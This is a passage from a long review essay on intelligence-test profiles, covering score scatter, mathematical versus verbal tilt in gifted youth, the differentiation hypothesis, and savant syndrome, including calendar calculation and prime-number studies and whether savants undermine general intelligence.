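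In *Does Scatter Matter?*, Slaughter found that the full-scale score still predicted academic achievement in people with uneven profiles, although psychologists have also learned in training that a very uneven profile invalidates the total. The study used adult Wechsler scores from 1,211 people referred to a university clinic for assessment, 616 of whom had significant gaps between their index scores. In that uneven group, individual index scores added only trivial amounts to the prediction. Schoolwork draws on a mixture of abilities, so an average can predict average marks quite well even for someone whose separate scores are far from that average.

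Some gaps between scores correspond to something outside the test. Riccio and Hynd found that children with a smaller left planum temporale, a part of the brain involved in understanding language, scored more than 15 points higher on perceptual organisation than on verbal comprehension. But this is a difference between groups, whereas a clinician has to infer the cause of one child's gap, and gaps of 15 points are common among children in general.

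The case against interpreting subtest profiles seems strong to me, and it would take a good retest study to reverse it. The case against interpreting index scores depends more on the particular gap. The sample child's 29-point gap is nearly five times the standard error. A psychologist who already suspected a memory problem from the child's schoolwork would have reason to take it seriously, much more than one who noticed it only after scanning all ten pairs of indexes.

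### Mathematical and verbal tilt

The best evidence for profiles comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), a US project designed to follow very able children for 50 years. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park (2007) analysed 2,409 of its participants. He also published this work with the project's directors, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow. The participants were all in the top 1% of ability for their age and had taken the SAT, a US college entrance exam, before they turned 13.

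The early testing matters because an ordinary test for 12-year-olds would have been too easy to separate these children. By the end of high school, the most able students all score near the top of the SAT, as Lubinski explains in Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007). This ceiling hides differences in level and also makes profiles look flatter, because a person's stronger score reaches the limit first.

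Park added each person's mathematical and verbal scores to get ability level, and subtracted the verbal score from the mathematical one to get ability tilt. He compared people who had gone into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) with people who had gone into the humanities. His data came from surveys at about age 33 and later searches of university websites, patents and book listings, done at least 25 years after the original test.

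| Group | Mean mathematical score | Mean verbal score | Sum | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorate in STEM | 642 | 499 | 1,141 | +143 |
| Doctorate in the humanities | 553 | 572 | 1,125 | −19 |
| Patent | 626 | 471 | 1,097 | +155 |
| Novel or other literary work | 561 | 567 | 1,128 | −6 |

The sums are nearly the same, and Park found that the STEM and humanities groups differed significantly in tilt, but not in level, in every comparison. He measured the differences in tilt with Cohen's d, the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.71 for people whose highest degree was a bachelor's or master's, 0.63 for doctorates, 1.62 for tenure-track university posts, and 1.67 for patents compared with literary works. At d = 1.67, a randomly chosen patent holder would have a more mathematical tilt than a randomly chosen author about 88% of the time.

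The d of 0.63 for doctorates looks wrong. The mean tilts of the two doctoral groups are 162 points apart, while a gap of 161 points between patent holders and authors gives a d of 1.67. Unless tilt varied far more among people with doctorates, their d should be about 1.6.

The total score still helped to predict whether people achieved any of these things, while the tilt helped to predict what kind of achievement it would be. People with doctorates, university posts, patents or literary works had higher total scores than the rest of the sample.

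Park's percentages imply roughly 177 patent holders but only about 37 literary authors among the 2,409, so tilt could not have predicted which 12-year-old would write a novel. The comparisons also pool both sexes, although boys had a more mathematical tilt than girls (d = 0.72) and 10.6% of the men held patents, compared with 1.3% of the women. Some of the apparent effect of tilt could therefore reflect other reasons why men and women entered different fields.

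The sample also favours profiles because it includes only unusually high scorers. This restriction of range usually weakens the correlation between the two tests, which makes the differences between a person's two scores more reliable. Tilt might be less informative among ordinary students, whose mathematical and verbal scores tend to correlate more strongly.

A person whose scores tilt towards one ability isn't necessarily weak in the other. A commentary from the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, describes a later follow-up of people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Those strongest in mathematics tended to go into computing and engineering, while those strongest verbally leaned towards the social sciences. Yet for 94% of them, even the lower of the two scores was in the top 1%. They could have managed either kind of work, so the profile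 is probably a better guide to what they chose than to what they were able to do.

These results are compatible with the failure of subtest analysis. Park compared scores on two long exams instead of ten or so short subtests, and used the comparison to predict a choice between fields, which a total score can't predict even in principle. He also looked for an average tendency across a large sample, whereas a clinician needs an accurate reading of one child.

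### Whether abler people have more uneven profiles

Spearman suggested that mental tests correlate less among abler people, an idea psychologists now call the differentiation hypothesis. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel revived it in 1989 with norming data from the Wechsler tests. *Intelligence and the Differentiation Hypothesis* (Deary, Egan and colleagues, 1996) reports the average correlations between subtests that Detterman and Daniel found in five IQ bands, along with those from Richard Lynn's similar analysis of Scottish children.

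| IQ band | US adults | US children | Scottish children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 78 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 78–92 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 93–107 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 108–122 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Above 122 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Among US adults, most of the fall in correlations between tests happens below an IQ of about 93. If a ten-test battery had the same spread of scores in every IQ band, the adult correlations would imply an average gap between a person's best and worst tests of 31 points in the lowest band, 39 in the middle and 40 in the highest. On these figures, a gifted adult's profile is barely more uneven than an average adult's, while the profiles of adults with very low scores are clearly flatter.

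Sorting people into bands by total score weakens the correlations between tests within each band, because among people with the same total, anyone who scores higher on one test must score lower on the others overall. Detterman and Daniel avoided this by sorting people on a single subtest. They also corrected for the narrow range of scores within each band, but that correction assumes the tests are related in the same way at every level, which is what comparing correlations across bands is meant to check.

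Deary and colleagues designed their own study so that it didn't need the correction. They had results on eight tests from 10,535 Irish pupils aged about 14 to 17. Using one test at a time, they selected groups equivalent to IQs of about 90 and 110 with the same spread of scores, then analysed the other seven tests. When they selected on verbal reasoning, the first principal component accounted for 43.6% of the variance in the lower group and 36.2% in the higher one, according to *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*. Selecting on spatial or numerical ability gave gaps of 6.7 and 5.3 percentage points in the same direction. The effect therefore also appears within the normal range, though it is modest.

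Blum and Holling's meta-analysis also found that, overall, average correlations and loadings on g fell as ability rose, and that the effect had hardly changed over a century of data. Individual studies are less consistent. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was larger in the less able half at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Norming data from later Wechsler tests in several countries did not support the hypothesis at all.

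Even a consistent pattern could come from the tests rather than the people who take them. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, objected that earlier studies had relied on groups with very low ability and on tests that did not distinguish well between more able people. When a test is too easy for a group, it measures the differences between them poorly, and its correlations with other tests fall.

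Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that illness, low motivation or trouble with the language could have a similar effect. Someone who feels ill does badly on every test. Such people are overrepresented in the low-scoring group, where they raise the correlations between tests even if ability has the same structure at every level. The simulation doesn't show how much of the observed effect this explains.

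Researchers have also asked whether abilities become more distinct as children grow up. The evidence conflicts more sharply here, since Blum and Holling found that correlations between abilities rose with age. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 US children from kindergarten to fifth grade. Loadings on the general factor stayed about the same, while most loadings on specific abilities, such as mathematics or reading, increased. A child's profile can therefore become more informative with schooling even if the total remains equally informative.

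Bardach and colleagues consider the evidence for differentiation by ability relatively consistent, but *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) describes the evidence on both ability and age as inconclusive. A small effect, concentrated at the low end of ability and partly produced by the tests, would explain this disagreement.

*Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* explains that, if the hypothesis is right, separate abilities should predict school achievement better among abler pupils, and the total score should predict it better among less able ones. Some studies have found this pattern, but *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* cites recent work in which the size and direction of the effect depended on the ability and the school subject. So a high IQ alone is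 not yet a good reason to rely on someone's profile over their total score.

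## Savant syndrome: definition, frequency and test profiles

Savant syndrome is outstanding skill in one area combined with a developmental condition or a general intellectual impairment. *The idiot savant* (Hermelin and O'Connor, 1983) describes a hospital patient who had little speech but played Mozart and Beethoven on the piano with a self-taught fingering technique. Gaps of 10 or 20 points between two abilities are common among schoolchildren, but this patient's gap was much larger. A single score is therefore harder to justify for savant syndrome than for any other human ability profile.

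The British physician John Langdon Down described the syndrome in 1887 from ten cases. He called it "idiot savant", combining "idiot", then a clinical term for severe intellectual disability, with the French word for a knowledgeable person. Darold Treffert, an American psychiatrist who collected cases for decades, proposed "savant syndrome" in 1988 because "idiot" had become an insult. *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants*, a disability-studies paper, argues for giving up the category altogether. The language of autism research has changed too. In *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) write "autistic individual" rather than "person with autism", as many autistic people prefer.

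### What counts as a savant skill

A skill can stand out compared with the person's own general level or with the general population. Hermelin and O'Connor verified special skills in 12 hospital patients, most with IQs between 30 and 75. Ten performed at a level that people of normal intelligence rarely reach, while the other two stood out only compared with their own general level.

The choice of standard has larger effects in an ordinary sample. Someone with an IQ of 60 who draws as well as the average adult is 40 points above their own level, but their drawings would not stand out. Someone with an IQ of 110 whose drawing would score 130 is only 20 points above their own level but draws better than about 98% of people. Comparing people only with themselves therefore tends to pick out those with low IQs, while requiring a skill that is rare in the population tends to pick out those with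 higher IQs.

*Savant Syndrome* (Treffert, 2013) sorts savants into three grades. People with splinter skills memorise things like sports trivia, number plates or train timetables, often obsessively. Talented savants have a musical, artistic or other skill that stands out from both their peers' abilities and their own other abilities. Prodigious savants have a skill so exceptional that it would mark a person without a disability as a prodigy or a genius.

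Treffert admits that the scale is subjective, and no test score marks the boundaries between its grades. *Tonight I saw a miracle*, a *Psychiatric News* article about his work, reports that fewer than 100 prodigious savants are known to be alive. Surveys usually count all three grades together, so their percentages mostly describe people with much more modest skills.

Older definitions also required an intellectual impairment. According to *An Investigation into the Clinical and Cognitive Correlates of Savant Skills* (Bennett, 2012), researchers reconsidered this requirement after reports of outstanding talents in autistic people with high general ability. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) describes the syndrome simply as prodigious talent alongside a developmental condition such as autism.

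Many more autistic people count as savants if the definition doesn't require intellectual disability. Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant*, counted 712 savants among 2,744 autistic children, or 25.9%. The savants' mean IQ was 96, with a standard deviation of 25. If those IQs follow a bell curve, only about 15% of the savants were below 70, the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Requiring an IQ that low would reduce the share of children counted as savants from 26% to about 4%. Daniel and Menashe nevertheless begin by defining savants as people with cognitive impairments, which doesn't describe most of the savants they counted.

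### The usual skills and the link with autism

Most savant skills fall into a few areas:

- calendar calculation, which means naming the day of the week for a given date
- music, including performance, perfect pitch and memory for pieces
- drawing, painting and sculpture
- arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers mentally
- memory for facts, dates or numbers
- mechanical and spatial skills, such as taking machines apart and reassembling them

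How common each savant skill is depends on how researchers find savants. Treffert and Rebedew (2015) analysed a registry of 319 cases. Among people whose skills dated from birth or early childhood, the main skill was music for 25%, memory for 20%, art for 19%, mathematics for 11% and calendar calculation for 5%. In a Finnish survey of facilities for people with intellectual disabilities, 62% of the 45 savants were calendar calculators and 7% were musicians.

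Part of the discrepancy arises because the registry lists only one main skill per person, and calendar calculation often accompanies another skill. Selection probably contributes too, since the registry grew out of letters, emails and press stories that reached Treffert. Journalists are much more likely to write about a gifted pianist than about a resident of an institution who can name the weekday of a given date.

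Estimates of how many savants are autistic vary for similar reasons. In the registry, 75% of the developmental cases were autistic, while Treffert suggested about half in an earlier review. Hermelin and O'Connor described four of their 12 patients as clearly autistic.

About 10% of the people in the registry acquired their skills after an injury or illness. In one case, an eight-year-old boy developed an exceptional skill at calendar calculation after surgeons removed the left hemisphere of his brain. Another report covered 12 people who developed artistic or musical skills during frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain.

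### How common savant skills are

The best-known surveys differ by a factor of about a thousand in their estimates of how common savant syndrome is. Treffert and Rebedew summarise the three oldest, by A. L. Hill, Bernard Rimland and Timo Saloviita's team. *Savant skills in autism* (Howlin, Goode and colleagues, 2009) combined parents' reports with test results, as did Meilleur and colleagues.

| Study | Sample | Method | Share with a skill |
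| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hill (1977) | About 90,000 residents of US institutions for people with intellectual disabilities | Reports from superintendents | 0.06% |
| Saloviita and colleagues (2000) | About 31,300 people served by Finnish facilities | Survey of the facilities | 0.14% |
| Rimland (1978) | 5,400 autistic children | Parents' answers to a postal questionnaire | 9.8% |
| Howlin and colleagues | 93 autistic adults | Parents' answers to a questionnaire | 25.8% |
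| Howlin and colleagues | 87 autistic people aged 11 to 48 | Wechsler subtests | 26.4% |
| Meilleur and colleagues | 254 autistic people aged 2 to 39 | Interviews with parents | 62.6% |
| Meilleur and colleagues | 40 autistic people aged 14 and over | Tests of pitch and pattern copying | 57.5% |

The two lowest figures cover people with intellectual disabilities in general, while the others cover autistic people only. The methods also differ. Hill wrote to 300 institutions and received 111 replies, with each superintendent reporting on about 800 residents on average. A superintendent would know about a resident who gave piano recitals, but could easily miss one who had memorised the bus timetable. Parents describe only one child and know that child far better, but they may be too generous, as some in Rimland's survey listed extrasensory perception among their child's special abilities.

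This makes it hard to say how much more common savant skills are among autistic people. Treffert compares a rate of one in ten for autism with one in 1,400 for other conditions, and attributes the second figure to the Finnish survey. He seems to have misread the Finnish rate of 1.4 per 1,000, which is about one in 700. Even with the correct number, he would be comparing parents' answers about their own children with institutions' reports on thousands of residents. Interviewing the parents of people with other intellectual disabilities would be a fairer test, and might well narrow the gap.

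Estimates of how many autistic people have savant skills also vary among studies based on parent reports, even when researchers use the same instrument. In the Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised, a standard interview, parents answer questions about isolated skills in areas such as music, drawing and computation. A skill counts if it is above both the person's general level and what is normal for their age. Sven Bölte and Fritz Poustka used a version of this interview in 2004 and found savant skills in 13% of 254 autistic people. Daniel and Menashe found them in 26%, and Meilleur and colleagues in 63%.

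Meilleur and colleagues suggest that their figure is higher because they also counted skills that people had since lost. This is a weak explanation, because in their own data only about 5% had lost all their skills, so counting only current skills would still have left the figure near 60%.

Memory explains more of the difference from Daniel and Menashe, who did not count it. Parents in the Meilleur study reported an outstanding memory in 52.5% of cases. But Bölte and Poustka did count memory and still found only 13%. The samples also differed in ability, with mean IQs of about 73 for Bölte and Poustka, 81 for Daniel and Menashe and 87 for Meilleur and colleagues. More able people are more likely to have a skill above the population's level, but that hardly seems enough to explain the difference between 13% and 63%. Interviewers may also have differed in how strictly they applied the standard.

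Age affects parents' answers too. Meilleur and colleagues found reported skills in 28% of children aged 2 to 5, 72% of those aged 6 to 13, and 78% of people aged 14 or over. A survey of only preschoolers would therefore have produced less than half the headline figure.

### Savants' scores on intelligence tests

Treffert reports that most savants have measured IQs between 50 and 70, although some reach 125 or more. In studies of autistic people, however, those with reported skills tend to have higher IQs than those without. In Daniel and Menashe's study, the savants averaged 96 and the other children 76, with a similar gap on verbal and nonverbal tests. In Meilleur and colleagues' sample, the averages were about 90 for people with reported skills and 80 for those without.

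These results don't show that a high IQ produces savant skills, because the interview measures skills against the general population, a standard that favours more able people. Developing a skill may also help a child do better on tests.

The relationship reverses when researchers compare a test score only with the person's own IQ. Meilleur and colleagues did this with a task that involved judging small differences in pitch and with a harder version of block design, a Wechsler subtest in which people copy a pattern with coloured blocks. They counted a peak if performance on either task was at least 15 IQ-style points above the person's Wechsler IQ, so people with lower IQs needed lower scores to qualify. People with a peak had an average IQ of about 89, compared with about 104 for those without one.

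The same problem affects the study's most striking comparison, in which peaks appeared in 57.5% of the autistic participants but only 13.2% of a non-autistic control group. The average Wechsler IQ was about 94 in the autistic group and 107 among the controls. An autistic participant with the group's average IQ therefore needed a task score equivalent to 109 for a peak, whereas the average control needed 122. Some of the difference in peaks must come from this 13-point difference in the score required.

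The autistic group outperformed the controls in pitch by 0.73 standard deviations. Its advantage of 0.45 in block design was not statistically significant. These differences are notable, but much less dramatic than the difference between 57.5% and 13.2%.

The autistic participants' strengths also depended on which test supplied the baseline. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, people choose the missing piece of a pattern, which requires very little language. The two groups scored similarly on Raven's, and the autistic group did no better on the pitch and block tasks than its Raven's level would predict. In the full sample, autistic people averaged the equivalent of 108 on Raven's and 87 on the Wechsler tests, although not everyone took both. The controls averaged 106 and 107, so the Raven's norms weren't simply more lenient for everyone. Many autistic people score lowest on verbal tests, and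 including those tests in the total can make every nonverbal score look like a strength.

Howlin and colleagues used a stricter rule for the Wechsler tests, counting a subtest score as a peak only if it was at least one standard deviation above the population average and at least two above the person's own average. Of the people with usable scores, 26.4% had such a peak, close to the percentage whose parents reported a skill. Only 8.6% had both, slightly more than the 7% or so expected if the two were unrelated. This comparison is rough because not everyone completed both assessments.

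Meilleur and colleagues looked more directly at whether a peak goes with a skill in the same area. Autistic people with reported drawing or spatial skills were not significantly more likely to have a block-design peak than others of similar IQ. A clinician therefore can't infer drawing skill from a high block-design score, or the reverse.

The evidence on music is less clear. People with a reported musical skill had about 20 times the odds of a pitch peak, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The study included only 40 people and the estimate was imprecise, so a strong link between pitch discrimination and musical skill remains possible.

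Tests of short-term memory give mixed results too. In the digit span test, the examiner reads out digits and the person repeats them in order. Hermelin and O'Connor cite one study in which savants managed between five and nine digits, significantly more than other people with the same IQs. In a more extensive study, savants averaged only 4.65 digits, but *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants with autism spectrum* (2017) reports highly superior working memory in children with savant skills. These groups may have had little in common beyond the label "savant", because many of the older studies were of people with severe intellectual disabilities. An outstanding memory for music or dates also doesn't imply a long digit span.

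### Leslie Lemke and other individual cases

Many famous accounts of savants include no test scores. Scientific American's *Islands of Genius* (2003) repeats the claim that the nineteenth-century pianist Thomas "Blind Tom" Bethune could speak fewer than 100 words but play more than 7,000 pieces. Bethune certainly gave concerts and composed. But his career depended on publicity, and he died in 1908, three years after the first modern intelligence test, so the numbers are best treated as part of his legend.

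Leslie Lemke, a blind American pianist, is better documented. Treffert gives his IQ as 58 on the Wechsler adult test, based only on the verbal subtests because the others require sight. After several further tests, a neuropsychologist placed his general functioning lower, in the range of 35 to 55.

The evidence for Lemke's musical feats ranges from anecdote to something close to a test. Treffert reports that Lemke, at 14, played Tchaikovsky's First Piano Concerto flawlessly after hearing it once as the theme of a television film. Treffert gives no independent check, and the film's theme probably included only a small part of the concerto.

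A 1989 study by Hermelin, Treffert and others is stronger evidence that Lemke could do more than copy what he heard. Lemke and a professional musician each heard a lyrical piece by Grieg and an atonal one by Bartók, then improvised on them. The researchers found a high level of musical ability in both men's improvisations and attributed the differences mainly to taste and personality. This finding was a judgement of two musicians rather than a score on a standard scale.

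Treffert also describes a videotaped concert at which Lemke played an unfamiliar piece about three seconds behind another pianist. The performance is good evidence of exceptional musical ability, but Treffert goes too far when he argues that it would be impossible if an IQ of 35 to 55 accurately measured Lemke's overall intelligence. The tests behind that IQ did not involve music, so they could have measured his other abilities correctly.

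Lemke's IQ of 58 is a reasonable guide to how he would cope with vocabulary, general knowledge or verbal reasoning, but not to how well he plays the piano. The full set of Wechsler scores wouldn't help either, because none of the subtests is musical. A profile can show a savant skill only if it includes a measure of that skill.

A separate problem is that, because he is blind, his score covers only part of what an IQ normally summarises. Tests that rely on language cause a similar problem for autistic people who speak little. The Raven's results suggest that a different test can help in such cases, but musical ability, which the score leaves out, needs a measure of music.

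A savant's profile can also change. Nadia, a British autistic girl, had no language when she began to draw with extraordinary skill at about three and a half. During her school years she learned to speak in two- or three-word sentences and gradually lost the ability to draw realistically. Treffert considers this loss exceptional and says he has not seen it in the many other savants he has known. Parents in Meilleur and colleagues' study reported loss more often, for 5% to 22% of skills, depending on the type. Most of these skills were less spectacular than Nadia's. A child who reads unusually early, for example, may stop standing out because other children catch up.

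## Whether savant skills count against general intelligence

People have long cited savants as evidence against general intelligence. If a single ability underlies every mental skill, it is hard to see how someone with an IQ of 60 could do anything outstandingly well. To judge this argument, we need to understand what savant skills involve. Calendar calculation is the easiest to study, because every question has a right answer and researchers can time the response.

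### How calendar calculation works

An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a given date moves forward one weekday each year, or two if a 29 February comes in between. Over four years it moves five weekdays, and over 28 years 35, which is five weeks. The calendar for any year therefore repeats 28 years later, unless a year such as 1900 or 2100, which is not a leap year, comes in between. It always repeats after 400 years. Some months in the same year also start on the same weekday, as March and November always do.

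With these rules, a person can find the weekday of 18 November 2050 from the single fact that 1 March 2022 was a Tuesday:

1. 2050 − 28 = 2022, so the two years have the same calendar.
2. November has the same layout as March, so 1 November is a Tuesday.
3. The 8th and 15th are also Tuesdays, and the 18th is three days later, a Friday.

Savants can rarely explain how they get their answers. *Memory in the Calendar Calculating Savant* (Heavey, 1996) reviews attempts to identify their methods. Some savants seem to use memory alone. One woman, blind from birth and with a verbal IQ of 51, could name the weekday for dates in only five years, about 1,800 dates in all. She answered instantly, practised whenever she had a spare moment and could say what had happened on each day.

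Memory is a less convincing explanation for George, an American twin who could name the weekday of dates across a range of nearly 40,000 years. The psychiatrists who studied him proposed that he had memorised 400 years of dates, about 146,000 in all, and subtracted multiples of 400 from more distant years. He could have memorised far less, because a year has only 14 possible calendars, seven for ordinary years and seven for leap years, depending on the weekday it starts on.

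In 1984, the London psychologists Neil O'Connor and Beate Hermelin timed eight savants on dates between 1963 and 1993. The savants became slower and made more mistakes as the dates moved further from the present, in either direction. O'Connor and Hermelin took this as evidence that the savants weren't relying on memory alone, since a memorized date should be equally easy to recall whatever its year. But people probably think about recent dates more often, which would also make those dates quicker to recall.

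Their 1986 experiments are more persuasive because they tested particular rules. Eight savants answered pairs of dates from the same year. Six of the eight were significantly faster on the second date when the two months shared a layout, and some were slower on it when the months didn't match.

Another experiment tested whether the savants used the 28-year rule. In 1984, they answered questions about dates 18 and 28 years in the past and future. They were faster on 1966 than on 1956, but faster on 2012 than on 2002, although 2012 was ten years further off. They seem to have remembered much of the recent past but used the rule for years whose calendars they had probably never seen.

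Heavey tested the memories of ten calendar calculators, most of them autistic. They recalled more calendar-related items than people of the same age, verbal IQ and diagnosis, but no more of anything else. Chess masters similarly have excellent recall of positions from real games but ordinary recall of randomly placed pieces. Savants have a large, well-organised store of knowledge about one subject, which doesn't require an exceptional general memory.

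A person could also follow the calendar's rules without knowing them. In 1990, Dennis Norris built a neural network that learned to give weekdays for dates it had never seen, although it did no arithmetic and contained no stated rules. It succeeded only when he trained it in stages, first on days within a month, then on months within a year, and then on different years. The network shows that a system can answer correctly without being able to state a method, though it doesn't show that savants learn this way.

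### How much practice explains

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson attributes expert performance to years of deliberate practice, and he and a colleague extended this explanation to savants. As support, they cited a college student who had learned to calculate dates by memorising a formula. Heavey objects that the student's success with a formula doesn't show how savants acquired the skill without one, and usually without a teacher.

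O'Connor and Hermelin followed two ten-year-old boys who were calendar calculators, both with IQs of 90, for 18 months. The boys were already as fast as adult savants, and over four rounds of testing they became neither faster nor more accurate. This is evidence against steady improvement with practice. But practice may still have mattered earlier, since both boys had been interested in calendars from the age of six and may have reached a plateau by ten.

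A better test would give a savant something new to learn. Pring and Hermelin (2002), in *Numbers and Letters*, tried this with Peter, an autistic man of 46 who could calculate dates across about 300 years. They compared him with a mathematics professor and a department secretary. Each participant heard a number from 2 to 25 and had to name the letter at that place in the alphabet. The secretary took an average of 2.1 seconds for letters near the start and 5.2 seconds for those near the end, as if she were counting from A. Peter took 1.7 seconds for letters near the start and 1.6 seconds for those near the end.

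In the harder version, five alphabets ran one after another, so 27 was A again. To find the letter for 67, a person can subtract two alphabets, or 52, which leaves 15, the letter O. The secretary made so many mistakes that her results were unusable. The professor was faster overall, but Peter made no errors. Pring and Hermelin conclude that practice alone can't explain his ability. But Peter could already add in 26s and knew the numbers of many letters, so the task was less unfamiliar to him than a new calendar would have been.

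### Finding prime numbers

Work on prime numbers gives stronger evidence that a person with a low IQ can do complex calculations. In *Factors and primes*, Hermelin and O'Connor (1990) compared an autistic young man, known as M.A., with a man who had a mathematics degree. They asked both to factorise numbers of three to five digits, pick out primes from a list and generate primes themselves. The two made similar numbers of mistakes, often on the same items, but M.A. was much faster.

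Their similar mistakes suggested a shared method, perhaps the one that the Greek mathematician Eratosthenes described, which tests whether a number is prime by dividing it by every prime up to its square root. For 1,009, whose square root is just under 32, this means 11 divisions, from 2 up to 31. None comes out exactly, so 1,009 is prime. For 1,003, the seventh division, by 17, comes out exactly, so 1,003 is not prime and the remaining divisions are unnecessary.

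Someone who identifies primes by trying divisions should take longest over primes, because only primes require every division, while someone who has memorised a list of primes should recognise them quickly. In *A specific calculating ability*, Anderson, O'Connor and Hermelin (1998) measured how long mathematics students took to divide by different primes, and used these times to simulate both methods. The division method fitted the savant M.A.'s response times well, as it did the students', but the memory method did not.

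### The experiments by Hughes and colleagues

Hughes and colleagues looked for traits that distinguish autistic savants from other autistic people. In their first experiment, they gave online questionnaires to 44 autistic adults who reported a skill beyond the abilities of the general population, 36 autistic adults without one, and 31 controls with neither autism nor a savant skill.

The savants scored higher than the other autistic adults on four measures:

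- sensitivity to sounds, lights and other sensations
- systemising, which is the drive to look for rules and patterns
- technical and spatial interests and abilities
- obsessional traits that involve worry or getting things "just right"

The two autistic groups did not differ significantly in social skills, communication, imagination, attention to detail or a preference for details over the whole. The result for attention to detail was too uncertain to rule out a difference.

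These findings depend on self-reports. Someone who considers themselves gifted at mathematics is likely to agree that they are fascinated by numbers, which was one of the technical-interest questions. Hughes and colleagues offer some validation, since people who reported more skills also scored higher on technical and spatial traits (r = 0.43). But the same people reported both their skills and their traits, so a general tendency to rate oneself highly could produce the correlation. A test of the skills would have been much more convincing.

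The second experiment did include a test. The researchers taught calendar calculation to 58 adults, none of whom reported already having the skill. Three short tutorials covered rules for the year 2015, such as which months share a layout. Participants then answered 40 questions by choosing a weekday. Half of the questions had the same answer as the previous one because the two months shared a layout. The times below are for the other half, which was harder.

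| | Autistic savants | Other autistic adults | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 13 | 10 | 35 |
| Average correct out of 20 | 14.7 | 11.6 | 15.4 |
| Time per harder question | 17.8 seconds | 12.1 seconds | 12.1 seconds |

Guessing would give about three correct answers out of 20. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the savants were significantly slower than both other groups on the harder questions. All three groups had performed about equally well on simple addition beforehand.

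Hughes and colleagues suggest that the savants were checking their answers more carefully, which would match their scores for getting things "just right". They may instead have found the task harder. The addition test can't show which explanation is right, because nearly everyone got at least 19 of its 20 questions right. The researchers also treat the savants' ordinary accuracy as evidence that savants are not unusually good at detecting patterns. This seems too strong, since the tutorials gave everyone the patterns. A fairer test would show people calendars and leave them to discover the rules.

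### Four explanations of savant skills

Any explanation of savant skills has to account for their link with autism, and most begin with how autistic people process information. The psychologist Uta Frith proposed in 1989 that autistic people have weak central coherence, meaning that they tend to process details separately instead of combining them into a whole. In a block-design experiment, autistic people outperformed controls when they saw the whole pattern, but not when the researchers had already divided it into blocks. Their advantage apparently came from being better at dividing the pattern themselves.

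Weak central coherence could help someone draw what is in front of them. How it would help with calendars is less obvious, because calendar calculation requires finding connections between dates. Pring and Hermelin suggest that separately stored dates are easier to rearrange and link in new ways. However, *Calendrical calculation and intelligence* (O'Connor, Cowan and Samella, 2000) reports that ten calendar calculators had unexceptional block-design scores, which suggests that the skill doesn't require weak central coherence.

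The Canadian researcher Laurent Mottron's theory of enhanced perceptual functioning starts from superior perception of details, without assuming any difficulty with the whole. A related idea, veridical mapping, is that autistic people are especially good at matching the structure of one system to that of another. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes an autistic man, FC, who answered 18 of 20 date questions correctly. He matches weekdays to musical notes, from C for Monday and D for Tuesday up to B for Sunday. His account is an unusually clear example of such a mapping, though it doesn't show that he needs the notes to get the answer.

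Simon Baron-Cohen attributes savant skills to systemising, which he thinks leads people to look for rules of the form "if p, then q". Calendars, music and arithmetic contain many such rules. The savants had higher systemising scores in the first Hughes experiment, which supports his explanation. The support is modest because a shorter systemising scale in the same experiment showed no difference between the two autistic groups.

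Researchers who attribute savant skills to practice disagree about why savants practise so much. Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital suggested that people who pay less attention to others have more time and mental resources for a narrow interest. Julia Simner and her colleagues proposed obsessiveness instead. Hughes and colleagues found that savants scored higher on one kind of obsessional trait but did not differ in social skills, which favours Simner's explanation. It is unclear whether obsessiveness leads to the skill or years spent on a skill make people more particular about getting it right.

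These explanations are compatible. Systemising or obsessiveness could explain why a child spends hours with an almanac, while superior pattern detection could explain why that child learns more from it than others would. None of them yet explains why one autistic child develops an outstanding skill and another with similar interests does not.

### The argument against a general ability

The argument from savants has two premises and a conclusion:

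1. Some people with low IQs have outstanding skills.
2. If one general ability governed every skill, nobody with a low IQ could have an outstanding skill.
3. Therefore, no general ability governs every skill.

The British psychologist Michael Howe accepted a strong form of this conclusion. He considered savants extreme examples of an independence between skills that exists in everyone, and denied that g explains anything about exceptional ability. Hermelin and O'Connor thought savant skills were largely separate from general intelligence, but that general intelligence limits how far a talent can develop.

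The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of g has to reject one of them.

### Whether the skills are outstanding and the IQs low

Calendar calculation is weaker evidence against general intelligence than it appears. Controls in the second Hughes experiment answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly after about 35 minutes of training, though only for a single year. Tes' *It will happen on the 32nd of the month* describes a Princeton mathematics professor who devised his own method as a teenager and was faster on twentieth-century dates than all but one of six savants. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* suggests that the skill is rare in the general population partly because few people are interested in learning it.

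M.A.'s work with primes is harder to dismiss, since he was faster than a mathematics graduate at a task the graduate had good reason to be able to do. Many people also try to learn music and drawing, so someone who excels at either has outperformed many others who tried.

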